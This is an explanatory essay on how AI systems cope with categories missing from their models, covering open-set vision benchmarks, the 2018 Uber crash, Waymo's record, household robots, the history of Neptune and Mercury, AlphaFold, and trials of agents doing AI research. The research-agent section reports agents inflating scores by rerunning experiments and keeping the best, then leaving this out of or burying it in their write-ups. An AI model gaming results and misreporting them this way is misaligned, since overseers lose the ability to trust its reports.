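The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a random new image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. Random guessing gives 0.5. With ten known and ten new classes of small everyday images, scoring by the maximum logit reached 0.757. Scoring by how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes reached only 0.540. Training pushes the known classes away from the center of the feature space, while most new images stay near the center, so they don't stand out.

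When Dietterich and Guyer also trained the network on 80 other classes, none of which appeared in the test, the AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the unfamiliarity score still used only the ten known classes. An ontology larger than the task requires can therefore help an agent notice objects missing from it. A new object can still escape notice if it appears beside a familiar one, because the familiar object keeps the maximum logit high. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating each object first and scoring it separately.

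### What newer vision models recognize

*CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) applied extra classes to insects. An unknown moth usually closely resembles one or two known species, so the program learns a separate boundary around each known species, using other species that look like it. *CUBE* tested the program on Central American insects from the benchmark introduced in *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025). A version that also used each photograph's location named 95.2 percent of images of known species correctly. Its AUROC was 0.960 for unknown local species and above 0.99 for species from elsewhere and for insects other than moths.

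Tan and colleagues also tested the program on images from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. At the setting that caught 95 percent of the unknown species there, the version without location data also flagged 16.1 percent of the known ones. Its equal error rate is therefore between 5 and 16 percent, compared with 20 percent for the stream insects in 2011, though the insects and photographs are different. Adding location data raised the false alarm rate from 16.1 to 19.5 percent.

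Even the lower rate produces many false alarms when new species are rare. If one insect in a hundred is new, a sample of 10,000 yields 95 correct alarms and nearly 1,600 false ones. The program's usefulness therefore depends on how often unlisted insects turn up, which researchers can learn only from samples that nobody has selected. For *AquaMonitor*, Impiö, Rehsen and colleagues (2025) collected such a sample by photographing every specimen they practically could from two years of routine water monitoring. It contains 43,189 specimens, eight times as many as the older project had.

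Open-vocabulary models have no fixed list of labels. They learn from captioned pictures how well any phrase matches any image, so a user can add a class by typing its name. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) introduced a model of this kind for living things. In *ShellfishNet* (2026), it identified 88.0 percent of shellfish images from their scientific names alone, while the best model trained specifically for the task averaged 84.4 percent. The comparison may favor BioCLIP 2, because some of the test images could have been among the 214 million it trained on.

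Open vocabularies also work for finding objects within a scene. The usual score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is highest when a program finds every object with no false detections. The larger model in *VL-DINO* (2026) scored 50.0 on COCO, a benchmark of common objects, without training on it. On LVIS, which has a much longer list of objects, it scored 40.2 overall and 41.8 on the rare ones, so rare objects no longer lowered its score.

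Results are much worse for images that seldom appear online. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) found that leading open-vocabulary models scored below 2 percent on difficult sets of medical images unless they first received examples. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models that match images with phrases on 560 unusual concepts, including recent products of culture and technology, fictional things and familiar things from odd viewpoints. The best model recognized 79.8 percent of the images in the full set and 59.6 percent in a harder subset. Models from 2025 averaged 52.4 percent there, only a point more than those from 2024. Luo and colleagues had removed images that resembled common categories, so these rates are lower than they would be for ordinary photographs.

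A large vocabulary also doesn't ensure that a model can tell when nothing in it fits. *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025) showed 12 general-purpose models photographs of 100 known insect species and 100 rare or possibly undescribed ones, and told them to answer "Unknown" when uncertain. The models correctly declined to name between 55 and 88 percent of the images of rare or possibly undescribed species. But Claude 3 Opus, which scored 88 percent, also declined to name any of the known species.

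If a model answered "Unknown" at random, its success rates on known and novel species would add up to about 100%. The highest total was 116%, for GPT-4.1, so even the best of these models could barely tell known species from novel ones. All 12 models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about their successors.

### Limiting where a car may drive

The image programs in SAIL-ON needed someone to label unfamiliar things, but an automated car can slow down for an object it cannot identify. Its designers can also limit what it encounters by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it may drive, such as its roads, speeds and weather.

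Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, had such limits in 2018, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash there. The self-driving software would start only on routes that Uber had already mapped, and it could drive the cars at up to 45 mph, but not on highways or in heavy rain or snow.

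These limits bring an open task closer to a closed one by removing whole classes of events. A car that never drives in snow doesn't need a variable for it. But a company can exclude only conditions it can foresee and keep the car away from. Uber could not keep people from walking across the road, though it could keep its cars off highways.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, as one of Uber's cars approached at about 45 mph. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and it never settled on an answer:

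| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
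| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it repeatedly lost measurements that together showed something moving steadily across the road.

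A car at 45 mph needs a little over 40 meters to stop within the software's braking limits, so it had to start braking about two seconds before impact. The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to stop within those limits. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking to avoid hard stops for false alarms. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died.

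Uber knew that people cross outside crosswalks. Operators of its test cars told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians, and the company used motorized dummies to train operators for these encounters. The software had a class for pedestrians but assigned no crossing goal to those away from a crosswalk. In Dietterich's terms, such crossings were in the known universe but not properly in the modeled one.

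The crash could also have been prevented without a better model. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that simpler system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

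After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changed, and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. It then replayed the scene in a simulation with a software version from September 2018. The new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. This is the closest example in driving to a comparison of the same system with and without a revised model. But it covers only one scene, which the engineers already knew, Uber ran the simulation itself, and it had also changed the rules for emergency braking.

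### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis now have a long enough record to compare with human drivers. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It publishes these rates per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
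|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The human benchmark comes from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same cities. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human figure for injuries to account for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74 percent lower.

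The comparison counts crashes that were the other driver's fault, both for Waymo and in the benchmark. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected from the benchmark and 93 percent fewer with pedestrians, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. A car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind. Being hit from behind had also been the most common crash in Uber's test fleet.

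Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers has not shrunk as its service has grown. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first roughly 56 million driverless miles found 85 percent fewer serious injuries than with human drivers. Waymo analyzed the longer record itself, but it uses crash reports that US law requires and publishes a list of them so that others can repeat the calculation. This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than average human drivers on the same kinds of road, but it doesn't show how they compare with a sober, attentive driver in a new car.

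The injury rate also puts an upper limit on one part of the capability lost with a fixed ontology. A perfect version of Waymo's system that could revise its model at any moment would prevent at most 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, because that is the total rate. The true figure must be lower, because the total includes crashes that no revision would have prevented. However, this limit applies to software that Waymo's engineers keep updating and remote staff assist. Nobody knows what the rate would be if Waymo had stopped updating the software years ago and removed the remote assistance.

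### Stopped school buses

A failure that has not yet hurt anyone may not show up in injury rates. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for these buses and then drove past them. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin counted 19 cases, including one just after a student crossed in front of the car.

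The first case to attract attention seemed to be a perception problem. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes Waymo's explanation that the car approached from an angle where the bus's lights and sign were not visible. But the recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* describe a conflict between rules. Waymo had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses, so a car that had correctly stopped could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path.

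The model therefore had a variable for school buses, and the fault was in how the software used it. Software can have the right items in its list and still take the wrong action when two rules apply to the same item. The situation was also a familiar one, since the NTSB report on the Tempe crash gives a stopped school bus as an example of an event that Uber's operators could record on a tablet.

Waymo finished installing a software fix in November 2025 and announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December. The violations continued. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that five of the Austin cases happened in November, after updates meant to solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at the start and end of the school day, which would have narrowed its operational design domain,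 and Waymo refused.

Another failure in January 2026 came from the human backup. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked remote staff in Michigan, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. The car had stopped correctly and identified the variable that mattered, but the employee gave it the wrong value.

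In November 2026 US regulators opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Waymo has reported no collisions in these incidents. If its cars have now stopped making the mistake, the repair took several months and more than one attempt, even though the category "school bus" was already well understood.

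### When every traffic light goes dark

A power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, left traffic lights dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and there were so many requests at once that the answers came late and stationary cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service, then updated the software to give the cars information about power failures so they could proceed with less help.

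A single dark traffic signal was on the list, and the cars could usually deal with it. But when hundreds went dark at once, the remote staff became a bottleneck. A test of one car at one dark signal would not have revealed this, because the problem depended on how many other cars were waiting for an answer.

The division of labor was different when a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child had run out from between two vehicles in a line of traffic. The car, traveling at 17 mph, braked by itself but could not stop in time, and the child had minor injuries. Remote staff then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the curb. Staff can help choose what a stationary car does next, but they are too slow to help with braking, so the car has to handle the first second or two with the model it already has.

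Field records like these show how often unusual events happen on real roads, which the experiments with altered rules could not. They can't show how the same car would have done if it could revise its model, because no car in the fleet can. Comparing Waymo with human drivers doesn't help, because people differ from the software in eyesight, reaction time and attention as well as in their ability to form new concepts. Comparing this year's software with last year's is little better, because engineers change many things at once.

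### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Robot researchers can get closer to a proper comparison, because they can train two versions of a robot and test both in the same house. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence did this with its π0.5 model, which controls a wheeled robot with two arms. The chores included putting dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket. The company trained versions of the model on data from between 3 and 104 locations, then tested them in homes that were not in the training data. For comparison, it trained another version with data from the test homes.

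Performance in the new homes rose with the number of training locations. With 104 locations, the robot did about as well as the version that had already seen the test homes. So for these chores, a robot with broad enough training lost little by not adapting its model to each new home. The score gave credit for each step of a chore, so it doesn't show how often the robot finished the whole job. The new homes were also full of familiar kinds of objects, such as plates, drawers and beds. Physical Intelligence reported that the robot still had trouble with unfamiliar handles and cupboards that were physically hard to open.

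Results can be much worse when outside researchers set the tests. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a related Physical Intelligence model in their own laboratory. Over more than 300 trials, it completed about 42 percent of each task on average. That model controlled a different robot, so the figure is not directly comparable with the results for π0.5.

Feedback makes up for some of these failures, as it does in a refinery. *Robot Utility Models* (2024) tested robots on simple jobs, such as opening drawers and picking up bags, in places they had not been trained in. The robots succeeded on about 74 percent of first attempts. Success rose to 90 percent when a language model checked the result through a camera and had the robot try again after a failure, with no change to the model that controlled the robot.

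Refitting a model to its job can improve performance further. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence trained a later model, π*0.6, on the robots' own attempts at jobs such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, along with corrections from human operators. On some of the hardest jobs, this more than doubled the work the robots completed in a given time and roughly halved their failures. The gain is an estimate of how much performance a robot loses when nobody is allowed to refit its parameters to the job. The robots worked with kinds of objects their designers had already chosen, so the trial didn't test whether they could cope with a variable that was missing altogether.

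## Case histories and trials in scientific research

Research is a common example of an open task, but much of it needs no new kinds of variable. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus and Mercury strayed from their predicted paths. They explained Uranus's deviation within the existing theory by adding another planet, Neptune. Mercury's deviation required a new theory of space and time, general relativity. The observations alone did not show which deviation required a new theory.

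### Uranus and Mercury

By the 1840s Uranus was about 2 arcminutes (roughly a fifteenth of the width of the full Moon) from its predicted position. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. On September 23, 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin searched where Le Verrier suggested and found Neptune on the first night, within a degree of the predicted spot.

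Newton's theory could already describe another planet, since any planet is a mass with a position and a velocity. In Reiter's terms, the astronomers gave up domain closure, the assumption that they had listed every planet, but kept their vocabulary. Le Verrier's orbit was still inaccurate, placing Neptune about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, instead of 30. It was accurate enough to aim a telescope in 1846, but by 1900 it would have put the planet well away from its true position.

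In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point of its orbit closest to the Sun slowly moves around the Sun, and the pull of the other planets explains all but about 43 arcseconds per century of that motion (his own first figure was 38), which is less than one degree in 8,000 years. Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor then reported seeing a dot cross the Sun, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for about fifty years, often during eclipses, but never confirmed a sighting.

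Others refitted a parameter of the theory while keeping its variables fixed. Newton's law makes gravity weaken with the square of the distance, and in 1894 Asaph Hall proposed an exponent of 2.00000016 instead of 2. That gives Mercury the missing 43 arcseconds per century, but it also turns the Moon's orbit by about 140 extra arcseconds per century, which Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion soon ruled out.

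Einstein found the answer in November 1915. In general relativity, mass curves space and time, and an orbit's closest point advances on each trip around the Sun by

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is the orbit's average radius (half its longest diameter) and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.104 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury makes about 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds. Einstein had no free number to adjust, and the formula contains the speed of light, which doesn't appear anywhere in Newton's law of gravity.

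Astronomers who kept Newton's ontology could still predict Mercury's position well, with an error that grew by less than half an arcsecond a year. They could also add the missing 43 arcseconds per century to their tables without explaining them, much as a refinery controller corrects for whatever its model leaves out. But that correction would not help them predict something new, such as how far the Sun bends starlight that passes its edge. Einstein predicted 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian value.

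### Normal and revolutionary science

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn distinguished two kinds of research in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In normal science, researchers share a paradigm, which includes a theory, standard methods, model solutions and a fixed view of what kinds of things exist. They treat a failed prediction as a puzzle to solve within the paradigm, as they did in the searches for Neptune and Vulcan. In a revolution, researchers replace the paradigm, as they did when they abandoned Newton's gravitational force for curved space and time.

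Mercury's orbit is a reason not to rely on freezing an ontology during normal science and reopening it when failures build up into a crisis. Kuhn pointed out that physicists knew about the anomaly in Mercury's motion for decades without seriously questioning Newton, and that it did not help cause the crisis that led to relativity. Einstein wanted to reconcile gravity with his 1905 theory, in which no influence travels faster than light, whereas Newton's gravity acts instantly. An agent that waited for Mercury's prediction errors to become large would have kept Newton's theory for a very long time.

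The philosopher Stephen Toulmin objected that Kuhn's division between normal and revolutionary science is too sharp, because concepts change by small steps all the time. In 1930, Wolfgang Pauli proposed a new kind of particle, now called the neutrino, to account for energy that seemed to vanish in a form of radioactive decay. His proposal added a kind of thing to physics but preserved the law of conservation of energy. Kuhn replied to such criticism that a revolution can be small and may matter only to a community of perhaps 25 specialists. This preserves the distinction but makes it less useful as a guide, because if small revolutions are common, a researcher can't assume that an ordinary project will leave its ontology unchanged.

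### Proteins without their partners

Protein structure prediction is a modern example of a field that extended its ontology without a revolution. A protein is a chain of amino acids, almost all of them from 20 standard kinds, that folds into a particular shape. In a blind competition in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted these shapes from the amino acid sequence. Its median backbone error was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

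AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures using a fixed list of amino acids. By July 2022, DeepMind and its partners had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, while decades of laboratory work had produced fewer than 200,000 structures. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures.

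AlphaFold 2 represents each amino acid as a small rigid triangle of backbone atoms, plus angles for the atoms that branch off it. A ligand, a small molecule such as a drug that attaches to a protein, has no such backbone, so the program cannot take one as input or include one in its output, and therefore cannot predict where a drug will bind. It has still sometimes predicted the surrounding protein structure correctly. In one test protein, it accurately placed the atoms around a zinc ion, although it had no way to represent the zinc. Many of the real proteins in its training data held zinc in the same arrangement, so the variables it did represent carried information about the zinc.

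AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, covers ligands, ions, DNA and RNA as well as proteins. It still treats a standard amino acid as one unit, but it breaks a ligand into single atoms, so it can represent molecules that are not on a predefined list. On a benchmark of 428 proteins with ligands, it placed the ligand within 2 ångströms of its true position about 76 percent of the time. Vina, a standard program for this task, did so about 52 percent of the time even when given the protein's true structure, and AlphaFold 2 had no score.

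DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs made the extension, and David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had published a similar one two months earlier. Chemists had known about ligands long before AlphaFold 2, and public databases already held thousands of examples. In Dietterich's terms, ligands were in the known universe but outside the modeled one. The program could not have detected their absence, because its measure of success covered only the protein's shape.

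Even with the right variables, a program may not learn how they interact. Researchers at the University of Basel altered the amino acids in a binding pocket so that the ligand should no longer bind there, but AlphaFold 3 and similar programs often still placed it there.

### A model that learned orbits but not gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of gap between prediction and understanding. They simulated planets orbiting stars under Newton's laws, turned the positions into 10 million sequences, and trained a transformer to predict the next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in positions for solar systems it had not seen.

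The researchers next trained the same network to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force for 1 percent of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they searched for a short formula to fit the network's predictions of the force's strength. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. For one set of systems, the search returned cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance and the second mass. It returned a different formula for each of five sets.

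The data may explain part of the failure. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so the sequences contained little information about it, whereas the comparison model that recovered Newton's law received the true masses. But the network had access to distances, and three of the five formulas still left them out. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it had learned separate rules of thumb for separate cases. This is strong evidence that a model can make excellent predictions with the wrong variables, as AIXI-atomic did in theory.

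The same study includes a simpler task, much like de Blanc's corridor. An agent moves left or right along a line of five squares, and a network learns to predict its next move. All the networks predicted only legal moves. When the researchers retrained them on small tasks that depended only on the current square, the transformer often gave different answers for sequences that ended on the same square. It scored 0.48 for treating such sequences alike, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78.

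Vafa and colleagues retrained a network to draw the board in the board game Othello. It often drew the board wrongly, but the wrong board usually allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The network had probably kept the information needed to predict moves and merged positions that differed in other ways.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) sought to explain the result on orbits through inductive biases, a network's tendencies to learn one pattern rather than another when both fit the data. Earlier work supports this approach. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a network did recover Newton's law of gravity, after its designers had built his laws of motion into it. Because the designers had supplied the concept of force, the network only had to find how force depends on mass and distance.

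### Discovering what is already in the library

A language model has usually been trained on texts about Newton and Einstein, so it may recall a correct answer rather than discover it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how much this matters. For each pair of rival explanations, a small open-weights model from OpenAI had to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence. One pair was Einstein's account of moving bodies and Lorentz's aether theory, and another was dark energy and grey dust that dims distant stars.

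With the real names, the model was right in 87 percent of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced every name but kept the statistics on how well each explanation fitted, it was right in 48 percent, about the same as guessing. It still got the Einstein case right every time, because that case contains a formula that is recognizable even with its symbols renamed. On the other four cases, it was right in 17 of 48 trials. The model is small and the trials are few, but the experiment shows that a test of scientific judgment can easily end up measuring memory instead.

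A more thorough precaution is to remove the discovery from the training data. Hassabis has proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. Researchers have built models of roughly this kind, but have used them to answer easier questions. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, which was trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. It imitated the style of the period better than a modern model did, but its text was less coherent. It trained on 26.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while leading modern models train on trillions.

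*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to test whether language models with a historical training cutoff lack later knowledge. If a model with a cutoff of 1913 can answer a question about an event in 1950, some later text has leaked into its training data. Even a modern introduction to an old book can cause this. The test is biased toward events that modern models know about, because a modern model helped choose the events and score the answers.

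Even with a clean cutoff, a success would be hard to interpret. By the end of 1913 Einstein had published special relativity, a prediction that gravity bends light, and, with Marcel Grossmann, an early draft of general relativity. A model that completed the theory from those papers would have made an impressive advance, but it would not have invented curved spacetime unaided. A failure would be just as hard to interpret, since a small model trained on old books may be bad at mathematics.

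### Agents that do AI research

Testing a model on research published after its training ended avoids the problem that it may remember the answer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which the research group Epoch AI used this approach. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to invent a way of improving a language model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with SDPO, a recent human invention that neither agent had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

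GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains from outside the rules, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments and keeping the best score. If a method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

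Epoch AI later repeated the task with newer models that already knew about SDPO. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method derived from a partial version of SDPO, but it still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye also report that models fell short even when they were given the text of the paper, so the missing idea can't explain the whole gap.

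In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a broader assignment based on the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personalities that language models adopt and one about detecting when tables of data have changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments, and web access to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the result.

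The paper on personalities scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both of which mean rejection. The agents had read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without human help. Their first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with, but they tested them on small artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no solution of this kind was available.

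The agents also failed to use good advice. An AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

This study examines two projects closely, so it does not measure how often agents succeed. The graders had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not simply report finding nothing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's leading members already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without human help. They published the reviews and most of the records so that others could judge the work.

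### When the measure of success is fixed

The same models do much better when someone supplies a number to improve. In a trial by the company Prime Intellect, agents tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They started at 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726 in about nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap. None of the agents produced a fundamentally new method, and the changes that worked resembled ones already in the literature.

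Fable 5 closed most of the gap in this trial and made no progress in Epoch AI's, but the two tasks differ in more than their need for new ideas. The speed task has a long public history that an agent can borrow from. Kirgis and colleagues also note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. That may have lowered its score in Epoch AI's trial, though the model still did well on the speed task.

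Agents are also taking over more of the routine work in AI laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 35 percent for launching them.

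These gains may already be speeding up research overall. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version, and the estimate covers only abilities that are easy to measure. Still, the estimate suggests that agents can contribute a great deal to research without choosing its concepts or standards.

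### A missing concept, poor judgment or too little effort

When an agent fails at research, it may lack a concept, choose badly among the ideas it has, or stop too early. The records from Kirgis and colleagues fit all three explanations. The agents' hypotheses became narrower and duller as each one failed, which suggests a shortage of new ideas. Their reliance on hand-picked data suggests poor judgment, and their unspent budgets suggest too little effort. Some of the project's coauthors blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents reasoned badly or became locked into their first conclusions.

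A second run partly tested the effort explanation. Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the two questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, with software that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and still made no new contribution. The extra effort did not help much because the agent used most of the money on trying out hypotheses and had little left to test the best one properly. The comparison is imprecise because this run also used a different model and different software.

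Epoch AI's later tests did something similar for concepts, because the models knew the winning idea in advance. But Fable 5.1 may have abandoned SDPO because it made a coding mistake or misread noisy results, or it may have given up too soon on a sound approach. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the key idea to only some of the agents, let human experts choose the experiments for half of each group, and have every agent spend the same amount. They would also need many runs, and Kirgis and colleagues had only five, including two pilots.

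These trials also don't measure how much capability an agent loses when its ontology is fixed. Every agent could introduce new variables, and no trial compared an agent with an otherwise identical one that couldn't.

### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that AI systems fall short mainly because people supply both their concepts and their tests of success. They call the difficulty of inventing and keeping new concepts the vocabulary gap. For them, a new concept π must first save more description than it costs:

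L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f).

Here L(π) is the length of the concept's definition, and each sum runs over a family of tasks. L(f) is the length of the shortest solution to task f that a budget-limited search can find, and L′(f) is the corresponding length when the concept is available. The concept must also let the search solve some tasks within the budget that it previously could not.

Suppose twenty programs all need the same 30-line routine. Writing it out in every program takes 600 lines, while defining it once and calling it by name takes 50, 30 for the definition and one for each call. If a search can only find programs of up to 40 lines, it can find a program that needs the routine twice, plus five lines of its own, only when the routine has a name, because the name shortens the program from 65 lines to seven.

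Cao and Yang claim that no current system could form the concept of number on its own from pictures of five apples, seven chairs and three people. They report no experiment on this, and some evidence counts against the broader claim that machines only inherit concepts. The main exception they cite is DreamCoder, a 2020 system that solves programming tasks and adds fragments that recur in the solutions to its library as new functions. Given a set of physics formulas to reproduce, it built up operations on vectors and then a general inverse-square pattern, which it used for both gravity and electric charge.

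More recent systems have gone further. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean wrote and reused thousands of definitions, and GPT-6 Astra invented a notation for each unfamiliar game in ARC-AGI-3. But the Lean definitions mostly followed published mathematics, and each notation was for a single game. DreamCoder's inverse-square pattern relied on masses, charges and distances that its designers had already listed. These systems still coined useful concepts, so the vocabulary gap is narrower than Cao and Yang suggest. But none of them introduced a new measurable quantity, like the one Vafa's network needed, and then kept it and used it in other fields.

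In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician seemed to discover mathematical concepts by modifying small programs. Lenat later concluded that much of its success came from the programming language, in which random changes often produced something mathematically meaningful. Claims that a system has discovered a new concept therefore need careful checking, and a good test is to remove the concept and see whether the system does worse.

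The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging what a new concept is worth. Sometimes the test exists but is slow, as when a drug needs years of trials. In the harder cases, Cao and Yang argue, a concept's value can be tested only on tasks that nobody could state without the concept. A machine that sets its own standards can go wrong in other ways. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could revise its own rules for judging what was worth pursuing, and some rules survived by recording other rules' successes as their own.

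General relativity only partly supports the verifier gap. Newton's followers already accepted Mercury's unexplained precession of 43 arcseconds per century as a test, and Einstein's theory passed it at once. But Hall had also passed this test by altering the exponent in Newton's law of gravity, so the test could not settle the matter alone. Astronomers measured the bending of starlight during an eclipse in 1919. Physicists did not directly detect gravitational waves, which have no counterpart in Newton's theory, until 2015.

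## Economic evidence and field trials in strategy

People respond to what an agent does, and some study its habits to beat it, whereas Mercury's orbit did not depend on what astronomers believed about it. In a game such as poker, people can respond only with moves the rules allow, but in a market they can also change the terms or refuse to trade.

### A fixed strategy that nobody can beat

Suppose the loser of each round of rock-paper-scissors pays the winner 1, and nobody pays after a tie. A player who picks each move at random with a probability of one third will break even on average, whatever the opponent does. Against rock, for example, the player wins 1 with paper, loses 1 with scissors and ties with rock, each a third of the time. Knowing this strategy therefore gives an opponent no advantage against it.

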